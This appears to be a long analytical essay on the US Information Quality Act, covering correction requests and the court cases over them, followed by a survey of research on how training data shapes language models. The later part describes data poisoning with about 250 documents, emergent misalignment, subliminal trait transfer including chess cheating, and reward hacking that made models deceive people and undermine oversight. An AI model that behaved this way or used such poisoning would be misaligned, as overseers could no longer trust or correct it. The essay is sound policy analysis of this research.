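The Center for Progressive Regulation, a group of academics critical of the Act, published the 2005 report by McGarity and colleagues. They list seven ways in which petitioners had misused correction requests:

- to delay regulations that were already overdue
- to remove inconvenient information instead of correcting it
- to change policies
- to get around the procedures that other laws set for making regulations
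- to block action because evidence was incomplete
- to obtain underlying data without a freedom-of-information request
- to discredit evidence that companies had failed to keep out of court, or did not want to face there later

Several of the examples are persuasive. An employee of a water treatment company sought a new policy by asking EPA to raise its limit on bromate, a suspected carcinogen, a hundredfold. BMW asked EPA to reverse its finding that a factory had seriously broken hazardous waste rules, on the grounds that the factory had later complied. EPA refused after fifteen months.

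Other examples are weaker. The National Institute on Aging had told readers that smokeless tobacco was "not safer" than cigarettes. After a request from a conservative group, it changed the heading to "not safe" and kept its warning that the products can cause cancer. McGarity and colleagues treat this as an attempt to muffle health information. But the public seems to have lost little, because the requesters wanted the institute to recommend smokeless tobacco to some smokers and got only the removal of a comparison.

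A barium producer asked EPA to replace the agency's profile of the chemical with one by scientists the company had funded. EPA refused, but after an appeal it agreed to revise its summary and send it for further peer review. Whether this was delay, as critics can argue, or the procedure working as Congress intended, as defenders can argue, depends on whether the new summary was better, which the critics' account does not establish.

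The critics' best-known statistic is that industry filed 72 percent of requests. McGarity and colleagues took it from a July 2004 study by OMB Watch, which covered only the first year. OMB Watch counted 98 requests in fiscal 2003, while OMB had reported 35. OMB later raised its figure to 48, according to Inside EPA (2005). In GAO's two-year count, industry filed a little over half.

On either count, industry filed most of the disputes. Public-interest groups mostly chose not to file because they opposed the Act and feared that using it would slow regulation, so industry's larger share does not prove that agencies favored it.

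### The defenders' reply

James Conrad, a lawyer at the American Chemistry Council, asked in the title of a 2003 law journal article whether the Act's "antiregulatory costs" were "of mythic proportions". That October, John Graham, the White House official in charge of carrying out the Act, made a similar case in remarks on the White House website, rejecting the perception that the correction process was "a tool only for industry".

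Tozzi's organization, the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, agreed in *OMB Information Quality Act Report May Surprise Critics* (2004), saying that the Act had not crippled the government and that people would have filed the vast majority of requests without it. The second claim is true of the thousands of flood-map requests, but we can learn little from it about the scientific disputes that worried the critics.

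A better defense is that agencies can reject requests. Inside EPA reported that only 12 percent of the 85 requests OMB counted over the first two years had led to a correction, although 17 were still pending. But rejecting a request takes time. EPA took more than eight months to reject the bromate request and about as long again to reject the appeal. Requesters face no penalty for a meritless filing. Rejections would also have been less final if courts had agreed to review them, as the salt industry urged.

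The strongest counterexample is the 2004 Florida panther request, in which the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) argued that the Fish and Wildlife Service had used invalid analyses to inflate its estimates of the panther population. Inflated estimates can make an endangered animal look safer than it is, so in this case better data supported more protection. PEER largely got its way, but only after an appeal.

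PEER's director, Jeff Ruch, told Chen that public-interest groups had "far more opportunities" to expose industry's manipulation of agency science than industry had to expose bias against it. Rena Steinzor replied that even legitimate challenges drained agencies that were already under political attack. Ruch's prediction has not come true on a large scale, since industry filed most of the early requests and the total number stayed small. But the panther case shows that people can use the Act to challenge an agency that understates a risk.

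PEER also asked for corrections that the Service could make. The atrazine petitioners wanted EPA to disregard every study of hormonal effects until it had an approved test, so correcting a figure would not have satisfied them.

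## What happened when people sued under the Act

Requesters who lost at an agency could still sue in federal court. River shippers, the salt industry, a medical marijuana group, a cigar maker, a convicted doctor and several civil rights organizations sued under the Act, but none won an order requiring a correction.

The Act does not mention courts, so people who sued under it needed another legal basis. Some federal laws let people enforce them directly in court, which lawyers call a private right of action. Otherwise, people who object to an agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside an agency's final action. *Ossifying Ossification* (Clune 2006) explains two limits on these suits. Judges can review an action only if it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences, and they cannot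 review a decision that the law leaves to the agency's discretion. Anyone who sues must also have standing, which requires an injury of a kind that a court can remedy. Government lawyers have raised all of these objections to suits under the Act.

### The river and salt cases

The Army Corps of Engineers planned to change the flow of part of the Missouri River to comply with the Endangered Species Act. The Corps relied largely on a formal opinion from the Fish and Wildlife Service. A group of shippers led by Blaske Marine argued that the opinion was influential information and that the agencies had not released the data needed to check it.

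Judge Magnuson rejected a claim under the Information Quality Act in a brief section at the end of his 2004 ruling in *In Re Operation of the Missouri River System Litigation*. He found that the Act gave private parties no right to sue. He also found that they could not get review under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress had not defined "objectivity" or "utility" and he therefore had no "meaningful standard" for judging the agencies. According to OMB Watch's *Court Rejects Claim in First Decision on Data Quality Act*, this appeared to be the first court decision on the Act.

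OMB had defined both words two years earlier, but Kelly points out that neither side mentioned the definitions to the judge. Blaske had not filed a request for correction, and argued that its two notices of intent to sue under the Endangered Species Act counted as such a request. It did not raise the Information Quality Act on appeal.

All this made the ruling a weak precedent, and industry lawyers attacked it within four weeks. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness's *Industry Brief Seeks To Limit Precedent In Recent Data Quality Ruling* (2004) summarizes their complaint that Magnuson had offered too little analysis and had not properly considered an important Supreme Court test.

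They made that argument in the salt industry's case. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency, had suggested that eating less sodium would lower everyone's blood pressure. The agency drew on the DASH-Sodium trial, which outside scientists had run with federal money. In May 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the trial's unpublished blood pressure results for each subgroup. Those results could show whether eating less sodium helped only some groups, which would mean the agency's advice was too broad.

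The petitioners asked for data and did not yet ask the agency to change its advice. They relied on OMB's requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce influential results. Kelly explains that they probably could not use the Shelby Amendment, a 1998 law that lets the public request data from federally funded research. OMB had limited it to grants awarded or continuing after April 17, 2000, and the trial's grants were apparently too old. The agency refused the request, saying that it did not have the data and that the Act did not require it to get them from the researchers.

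A federal district court in Virginia dismissed the suit in 2004. It found that the groups had shown no concrete injury, that publishing health information had no legal effect and so was not final action, and that OMB had let agencies decide how much correction was appropriate. Clune notes that the groups had not specified their injury, so the judge had to guess that they feared losing sales if people ate less salt.

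In March 2006, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* solely because the groups lacked standing to sue (Luttig, 2006). The court described the groups as claiming a legal right to accurate information, and concluded that the Act "does not create any legal right to information or its correctness".

The absence of a right mattered because the groups complained only that they had not received accurate information, which is a legal injury only if a law entitled them to it. A company that loses sales has lost money whether or not it has such a right. The Fourth Circuit did not consider whether lost salt sales would have been enough for standing, so a company that could prove such losses might have had it, though it would still have faced the APA's limits.

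Government lawyers have relied on the salt decision ever since. Kelly argues that the lawyers misread it, because the petitioners wanted data and the judges did not discuss review under the APA. The facts support that narrow reading, but the court used broader language, referring to correctness as well as access and writing that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties".

Americans for Safe Access, a group that campaigns for medical marijuana, also lost when it sued to make the Department of Health and Human Services correct statements that marijuana had no accepted medical use. In November 2007 a California district court found that neither the Act nor OMB's guidelines created a duty that judges could enforce. An appeals court affirmed in 2010 on other grounds, according to the review of earlier cases in *Muslim Advocates v. U.S. Department of Justice* (N.D. Cal. 2019).

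### What the exclusion cases decided

Two appeals courts then rejected claims because they found that OMB's guidelines did not cover the information in dispute. Neither court decided whether a judge could review an agency's refusal to correct information that the guidelines do cover.

One case arose after Congress ended federal tobacco quotas in 2004 and charged tobacco companies to compensate the farmers. The Department of Agriculture divided the cigar makers' share of the bill by number of cigars, so makers owed as much for a small cigar as for a large one. By this count, Prime Time, which made small cigars, had between 4.81 and 7.78 percent of the market over three quarters. Based on retail sales data, its share was between 1.05 and 2.5 percent. Prime Time used the Act to ask the department to disclose and correct its data, but the department never replied.

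The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, affirmed the dismissal of that claim in *Prime Time International Company v. Vilsack* (Rogers, 2010). The lower court had found no right to correction and no final action. The appeals court instead relied on OMB's definition of dissemination, which excluded decisions about specific parties, such as the company's bill. It deferred to OMB under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

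Rogers also wrote that Congress had authorized OMB to develop "binding guidelines", a phrase that helps anyone who wants courts to enforce them. But she had already found that the guidelines did not apply, so she did not need to decide whether a court could enforce them.

Prime Time did win on the tobacco law. Rogers found that the law did not require the department to count cigars regardless of size, and sent the assessments back. She also called the gap between the two sets of market data "troubling".

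The other case concerned a 2009 Justice Department press release about W. Scott Harkonen, a doctor convicted of wire fraud. Harkonen said the release contained errors, and the department replied that its guidelines did not cover press releases. The Ninth Circuit held that OMB and the department could exclude press releases, and that this release fell within the exclusion (Justia, *Harkonen v. USDOJ*, 2015). The court applied *Chevron* to the exclusion and also used *Auer* deference, under which judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own rules.

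The Ninth Circuit said it had "no reason in this case to reach the broad question" of a right to judicial review. Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group, later cited both exclusion cases to argue that courts could hear claims under the Act. The cases do show that judges will examine whether OMB had the power to write an exclusion, but in neither did a judge decide whether an agency should have corrected information.

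Muslim Advocates also cited *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), in which the Seventh Circuit wrote in a footnote that the APA still let manufacturers bring a challenge they had framed under the Act. But the manufacturers were contesting regulations on commercial refrigerators, which the APA already let them do. The courts offered no remedy for reports that never became regulations, which had been the main concern of the Act's supporters.

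The Seventh Circuit's footnote quoted the D.C. Circuit's 2015 decision in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA*, a dispute over which areas met an ozone standard. In the quoted sentence, the D.C. Circuit said that "almost every court" to consider such a claim had found that the Act gave outsiders no legal rights. The sentence reads as a description of other courts' decisions, but in *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023) the D.C. Circuit cited it as its own earlier holding. Anyone suing in Washington now has to overcome that view, although the 2023 judgment is unpublished and so carries less weight.

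### The terrorism report

On February 28, 2017, President Trump told Congress that, according to Justice Department data, the "vast majority" of people convicted of terrorism offenses since September 11, 2001, had come from outside the country. The next week he signed an executive order that restricted entry from six mostly Muslim countries and required the Department of Homeland Security to consult the Attorney General and publish figures on foreign nationals and terrorism.

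In their report of January 16, 2018, the two departments counted 549 people convicted in federal courts on charges related to international terrorism, and said that 402 of them, or 73 percent, were foreign-born. Of the foreign-born, 254 were not American citizens and 148 had become citizens (Wittes, 2019, *Case Closed*). The order had asked about foreign nationals, who made up only 46 percent of those convicted.

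The report also left out domestic terrorism, and it included people whom the United States had brought into the country to put on trial. Two of Wittes's colleagues had earlier made a rough estimate that, with both problems fixed, foreign-born people would account for 18 to 21 percent of terrorism convictions. The Justice Department later said it could find no records of how many people had been convicted of domestic terrorism, so it could not have supported the president's statement with its own data.

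Muslim Advocates asked the departments to retract the report on January 29. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of government power, filed a similar petition on February 8 with Wittes, the Brennan Center for Justice and others. The departments missed their deadline for replying, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Doubles Down on Faulty Terrorism Report* (2018). Muslim Advocates sued in California in April, and the other petitioners sued in Massachusetts in May.

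Public-interest groups had mostly avoided the Act until then. Tozzi told the Sunlight Foundation that he had always expected them to use it eventually and would be pleased if the courts strengthened it.

At first, both departments refused to correct anything. The petitioners appealed, and in December 2018 the Justice Department conceded that "information in the Report could be criticized by some readers" and that the eight "illustrative examples" of terrorists would lead some readers to question the report's objectivity. It said future reports would distinguish more clearly between the groups it counted, and that it would work with Homeland Security to separate out people brought to the country for trial. It dismissed mistakes about violence against women as "mere editorial error".

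The department still refused to withdraw or correct the report, saying it had presented the information openly enough. Homeland Security also rejected the appeal in February 2019, maintaining that the report met the guidelines.

Wittes had expected little from the petition and called the results "pretty astonishing". He said the department did not dispute any of the petitioners' arguments about the data. But the department made these concessions in a letter to the petitioners, and people who read the report online still saw the 73 percent figure without a correction. Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness wanted the petitioners to continue. In an editor's note on Wittes's article, *From Lawfare– Case Closed*, the Center warned that the report would stay up unless they went to court. It said its own interest was in showing that a judge could review the denial.

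The California case ended first. Muslim Advocates argued that the guidelines defined objectivity and the other terms in detail, a point Blaske Marine had missed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled in July 2019 that the definitions did not specify when an agency had to make a correction. OMB had required only the degree of correction that agencies "conclude is appropriate". She also ruled that denying a request was not final action because it had no legal consequences. The Justice Department had told her that the Act required it only to provide a process for seeking correction, according to Courthouse News. Muslim Advocates did not appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Muslim Advocates v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

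The Massachusetts case took much longer. The judge heard the government's motion to dismiss on December 4, 2019, according to Protect Democracy's *False Terrorism Report* (2018), but the suit did not end until July 11, 2023, more than five years after the petition. The plaintiffs argued that they had standing because they had to correct the report publicly themselves. The judge rejected this argument, Varona reported in *DOJ, DHS Get 'Inaccurate' Trump Terrorism Report Suit Axed* (2023).

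The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar theory that October, in a case with much weaker facts. Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth believes that explosives brought down 7 World Trade Center, a building that collapsed on September 11. The group asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to correct a 2008 report that blamed fire, and said it had spent several hundred thousand dollars on a study to rebut the report. The court held that this spending did not create standing, because no law entitled the group to a report with the conclusion it preferred. A separate law on building collapses required the institute to publish an analysis of the likely cause, and it had done so.

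### Whether courts should review refusals

Without judicial review, an agency decides complaints about its own work. The Justice Department helped write the terrorism report, ruled on the petitions against it, and argued in court that judges could not review the ruling. Kelly argues that institutions can bias their officials, sometimes without the officials realizing it, and that the public may trust disputed information more if a court can enforce the standards. Ben Berwick, a lawyer for the Massachusetts plaintiffs, told the Sunlight Foundation that people had few other legal tools against misinformation from agencies. Business groups also wanted review, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce renewed its call for Congress to provide it after losing the salt case.

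Clune, who co-wrote the 2005 report calling for the Act's repeal, gives several reasons why courts should not hear suits under it. Agencies already spend years preparing regulations to survive lawsuits, and she expects that suits over information would slow them further. Wealthy, well-organized groups would benefit most because they can afford to sue. Judges would have to make policy decisions that Congress gave to agencies, and already busy courts would get more cases.

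Her point about policy is persuasive for disputes like the one over atrazine. A judge deciding whether EPA could use results from an unvalidated test would also be deciding how cautious EPA should be about pesticides. In the September 11 case, a judge would have had to choose between competing engineering analyses. Her point is weaker for the terrorism report, because the Justice Department had already admitted some of the flaws. A court could have required a note on the report without ruling on immigration policy.

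Clune's warning about the courts' workload is harder to assess. Agencies receive few requests, but people might file more if they could sue over a refusal. Some companies might file mainly to threaten a lawsuit, and an understaffed agency might then drop an accurate statement to avoid being sued.

Congress could let judges check only whether an agency answered a request on time and addressed the arguments in it. Since 2019 OMB has required agencies to respond point by point, so a court would have a fairly clear rule to apply. Such review would help people whom agencies ignore, as the Department of Agriculture ignored Prime Time. It would have done little for the terrorism petitioners, because the Justice Department answered all their points and still left the report unchanged.

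### After *Chevron*

In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. This weakens the reasoning in *Harkonen*, because the Ninth Circuit upheld the press release exclusion partly by deferring to OMB. A judge who didn't defer might well find that an agency disseminates information when it issues a press release, since the purpose of a press release is to reach the public.

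The exclusion will probably survive anyway. The Supreme Court said that overruling *Chevron* did not by itself undo earlier decisions that relied on it, so *Harkonen* still binds lower courts in the Ninth Circuit. The Court also said that when Congress gives an agency discretion to fill in a law's details, judges mainly check that the agency stayed within its authority. The Act directs OMB to write guidelines, and Rogers had already read that directive as a delegation of power in *Prime Time*. The deference to the Justice Department's reading of its own guidelines rests on *Auer*, which the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019 but did not overrule.

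Even if a court struck down the exclusion, requesters would gain little. They would establish that the guidelines cover press releases, but they would still need standing, a final agency action and a standard a judge could apply, and the end of *Chevron* does not provide any of these.

No court appears to have reconsidered *Harkonen* on this point between 2024 and late 2026. The closest recent ruling concerned the Paperwork Reduction Act, the 1995 law that Kelly considers the foundation of the Information Quality Act. Several organizations sued after federal agencies removed four interactive environmental tools from their websites. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) dismissed the case for lack of standing. The organizations were complaining about missing rather than inaccurate information, so the ruling does not settle any question about corrections.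 But it suggests that standing remains a serious obstacle even under the older, more detailed law.

### What drafters can take from the cases

Gaps in the Act gave judges separate reasons to decline to enforce it. Congress did not define good information, so Judge Magnuson had no standard to apply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supplied definitions, but these did not solve the problem for Judge Corley because OMB had also let agencies decide how much correction was appropriate. Anyone drafting a similar law therefore has to say both what counts as an error and when it must be corrected.

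Congress also did not state that anyone had a right to accurate information, so people who complained only of inaccuracy had no injury that courts would recognize. It did not specify a remedy either. Judges can order an agency to do only what the law requires, and the Act does not clearly require an agency to change a report.

The tobacco law in the *Prime Time* case shows how a more complete provision works. It required the Department of Agriculture to base each company's bill on its market share. Companies could appeal with their own sales data, the department had to make any revisions needed for each company to pay only its correct share, and companies could challenge the result in court. The court sent Prime Time's bill back to the department under that law but rejected its claim under the Information Quality Act.

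## Experiments on how training data shapes what a model learns

Legislators could define errors in training data more clearly than Congress did in the Information Quality Act, but the definition would change what models learn only if it named a property of the data that affects learning. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, since models pick up common falsehoods from their training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of language models, called the resulting false answers "imitative falsehoods" and warned that making models larger would not be enough to eliminate them. If copying were the only way that data shaped a model, a more accurate corpus would make the model more truthful, and a law could require such a corpus.

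Researchers have since trained models on datasets that differ in one respect and compared the results. These experiments identify some properties of training data that legislators could regulate, but regulating accuracy is one of the less reliable ways to influence what a model learns.

### Removing a subject

The best evidence that a rule about data could work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and used a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology as a proxy for that knowledge. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, software first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This filter excluded 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

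The filtered models did much worse on the biology test and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. When the researchers hid the answer choices, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models largely resisted this training. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

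When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant biology paper in the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered questions about it well. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore regain much of the information that filtering removed.

The word list was also imprecise. For the last 50 billion tokens, the researchers compared the list alone with a two-step filter, in which a second program checked the documents the list flagged. The second program cut removals from 9.36 percent of documents to 4.96 percent, so nearly half of the flagged documents were probably harmless. A law that required developers to remove a subject would make them discard some useful text, but better filters need not take much computing power. The two-step filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

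O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models errors. They had an AI model rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then added the results to the training data. This did not suppress the knowledge any further, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess even though its facts were false, which would mean that a document's subject mattered more in this experiment than its accuracy.

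### Adding text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They added documents about AI systems behaving badly to the third version's training data, and documents about AI systems behaving well to the fourth's. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training data.

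The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

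| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the figures of 45 and 51 percent show little about a model's tendencies. The fall to 9 percent is much more convincing, especially because it also occurred in situations that the added documents did not cover. But the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking action.

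The difference remained after Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, so an inspector who had rated the four datasets by their content would have ranked those two models' data in the wrong order.

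The documents that helped most were also untrue. Other AI models had written them as news articles, research papers and stories about events that never happened. A law requiring every training document to be accurate would have excluded them. An exception for fiction might not have covered them all, because some did not look like fiction.

### When toxic text helps

Developers often remove abusive text before pretraining, and a legislator might reasonably require this. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the practice on models with about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied how much they added from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that its posts made up from 0 to 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture.

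Before any correction, training on toxic text made the model more toxic. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on clean text scored 41.4 on one set of prompts, and the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text scored 49.5. The researchers then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen trait as it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3, with little difference in their general performance. Strong steering lowered the scores to 19.8 and 2.6, but it damaged the 4chan model's general performance more.

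Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on enough abusive text represents abuse more distinctly from other things, so a correction can target it. The benefit depended on the correction method. Training on preferred answers reduced toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the mixed one, but ordinary fine-tuning left them less than two points apart. Steering became less effective again when more than 10 percent of the training data was 4chan text.

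To reconcile this with their own result, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. Their explanation fits most of the evidence, though Tice and colleagues reduced bad choices somewhat by filtering alone. It also suggests that a legal limit on toxic text could make some finished chatbots harder to correct. The limit would make more sense for a model that its developer releases without correction.

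### Narrow errors with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small set of bad examples could change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the examples, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe and reproduce the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

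Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

These results are better for an accuracy standard than they may seem. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers, or 75 percent of the code, was bad. Checking all 6,000 examples and fixing most of them would probably have prevented it. The researchers recommend that developers prioritize checking data used near the end of training.

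But the model learned more than the errors themselves. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model had learned from its pretraining text what such characters are like, and the bad advice made it more likely to write like one, so no single document contained the resulting behavior.

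Later training on about 120 examples of secure code also reversed the change, almost eliminating the malicious answers. Good pretraining offered less protection against misalignment from later fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that all four models pretrained on different amounts of text about AI became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

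Other researchers dispute how general the effect is. The same paper cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it brittle. Models at first seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on good examples, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the effect robust across model families but notes that the measured rate varies considerably with the judge used to score the answers. The effect is probably real, but its size is too uncertain for a legislator to turn the 25 percent figure into a legal limit.

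### Tracing behavior to training examples

A correction right would be more useful if a developer could find the examples responsible for a bad answer. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made some progress on this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by estimating each example's influence with a formula from statistics, −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ. Here ∇ℓ describes how the example pushes the model's parameters during training, and ∇φ describes how changes in those parameters affect the behavior in question. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training error as the parameters change.

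The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, more than 1,000, and trained it again. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

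A program that scores text for harmfulness was a poor guide to which examples to remove. When the researchers removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores, the rate did not change significantly. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a regulator could not draw up one list of examples to remove for every developer.

This kind of tracing starts from bad answers a model has already given, and it requires access to the model's parameters. It also covered a few thousand examples rather than the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus. It could help a developer investigate a faulty fine-tuning set, but it would not yet let a company tell someone which web page caused a chatbot to describe them wrongly. Even if the company found the page, it would still have to remove the information from the finished model.

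### What inspection would miss

Some harmful documents are too rare for an inspector to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents it takes to give a model a hidden fault by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the fault.

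For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, so a legal limit on the percentage of bad material would not have caught them. Sampling would be unlikely to catch them either, which matters for rules such as China's that rely on a sample to assess a body of data. If the model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

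Reading every document would not always help. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the cat. An accuracy standard cannot be applied to these lists, because random numbers are neither true nor false.

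Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was fragile and depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and generally also when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found that the basic method worked in only one of four models.

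Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, then repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with all its parameters adjusted named the cat 3 percent of the time, and one with the smallest possible addition named it 87 percent of the time. More lists strengthened the effect, and with far more it also appeared under full fine-tuning. So the effect depends heavily on the training method, as Nief and colleagues said, but it is more than an artifact of LoRA. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, and presents a method for detecting and preventing it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images, though its strength varied.

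In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more serious than a fondness for cats. They trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model that cheated at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without this training. It had learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. In another experiment, they trained a student only on the text of a teacher's answers. The teacher had been trained to count letters, and its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

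Choosing which data to train on can also give a model a trait, even when no text is added or changed. Feng and colleagues tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which software searches an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps the pairs that best fit a hidden instruction. Student models trained on those pairs can pick up the bias in that instruction.

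In the original experiments, the number lists passed the teacher's trait to the student only when both came from the same base model. Later researchers have found weaker transfer between different base models. An inspector would therefore learn more from knowing which model produced the data than from reading it.

### Whether labels help

A law could let developers keep false or harmful text as long as they labeled it, and some evidence supports this approach. Paulo and colleagues note that Betley's team found training on insecure code did not cause misalignment when the requests said the code was for educational purposes. The code was just as insecure, but the context changed what the model learned from it.

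Developers now use this deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed training prompts to openly ask for the bad behavior in the answers, such as code written only to pass the tests provided. In four settings, the models learned less of that behavior but still learned most of the skill. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues got similar results by adding a single instruction to the training data. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models, but it protects only partly against cheating in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested something closer to a legal label, a special tag that marks documents as quarantined. The tag reduced the spread of bad behavior, but less than inoculation prompting did.

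Warnings about false claims have worked much less well. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described a claim and said it was false. The models answered questions as if the claim were true. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes one such claim, that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic sprint. Adding a correction, such as the name of the real winner, helped, but across six such claims the models still treated the false version as true 39.9 percent of the time. Mayne and colleagues found the same problem with claims labeled as fiction, and training on conversations marked as malicious could teach a model to behave maliciously.

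*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that disclaimers weakened a model's acceptance of outrageous claims but had little effect on plausible ones, which are the most likely to mislead people. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter wondered whether models had learned to discount such labels because people on the web call all sorts of things "fake news". That is speculation, and labels might work better if they appeared consistently throughout pretraining.

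These results are hard to reconcile with the success of inoculation. It may matter that an inoculation prompt asks for the bad behavior, whereas a warning only comments on it. Whatever the explanation, training on a fully accurate fact-check can still teach a model the rumor it corrects.

### Training without documents

In reinforcement learning, there may be no faulty document to label. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues used graders that rewarded wrong answers in four subjects, including health and law. The models became broadly misaligned, although the grader gave them only scores. An official who inspected the questions would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the grader.

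Wang and colleagues also trained models that cheated on real programming tasks. These models deceived people more often and were more likely to undermine oversight, though they did not become generally malicious. A developer could cause these changes by accident if its tests were easy to cheat on.

Synthetic data, which AI models write for training other models, often contains too many documents for people to read. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million for their experiment. Feng and colleagues point out that models now also filter pretraining text, label which answers are better and judge other models' output. A law that defined training data as a collection of documents would miss much of this unless it also covered the instructions that developers gave those models and the graders they used.

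### What a law could name

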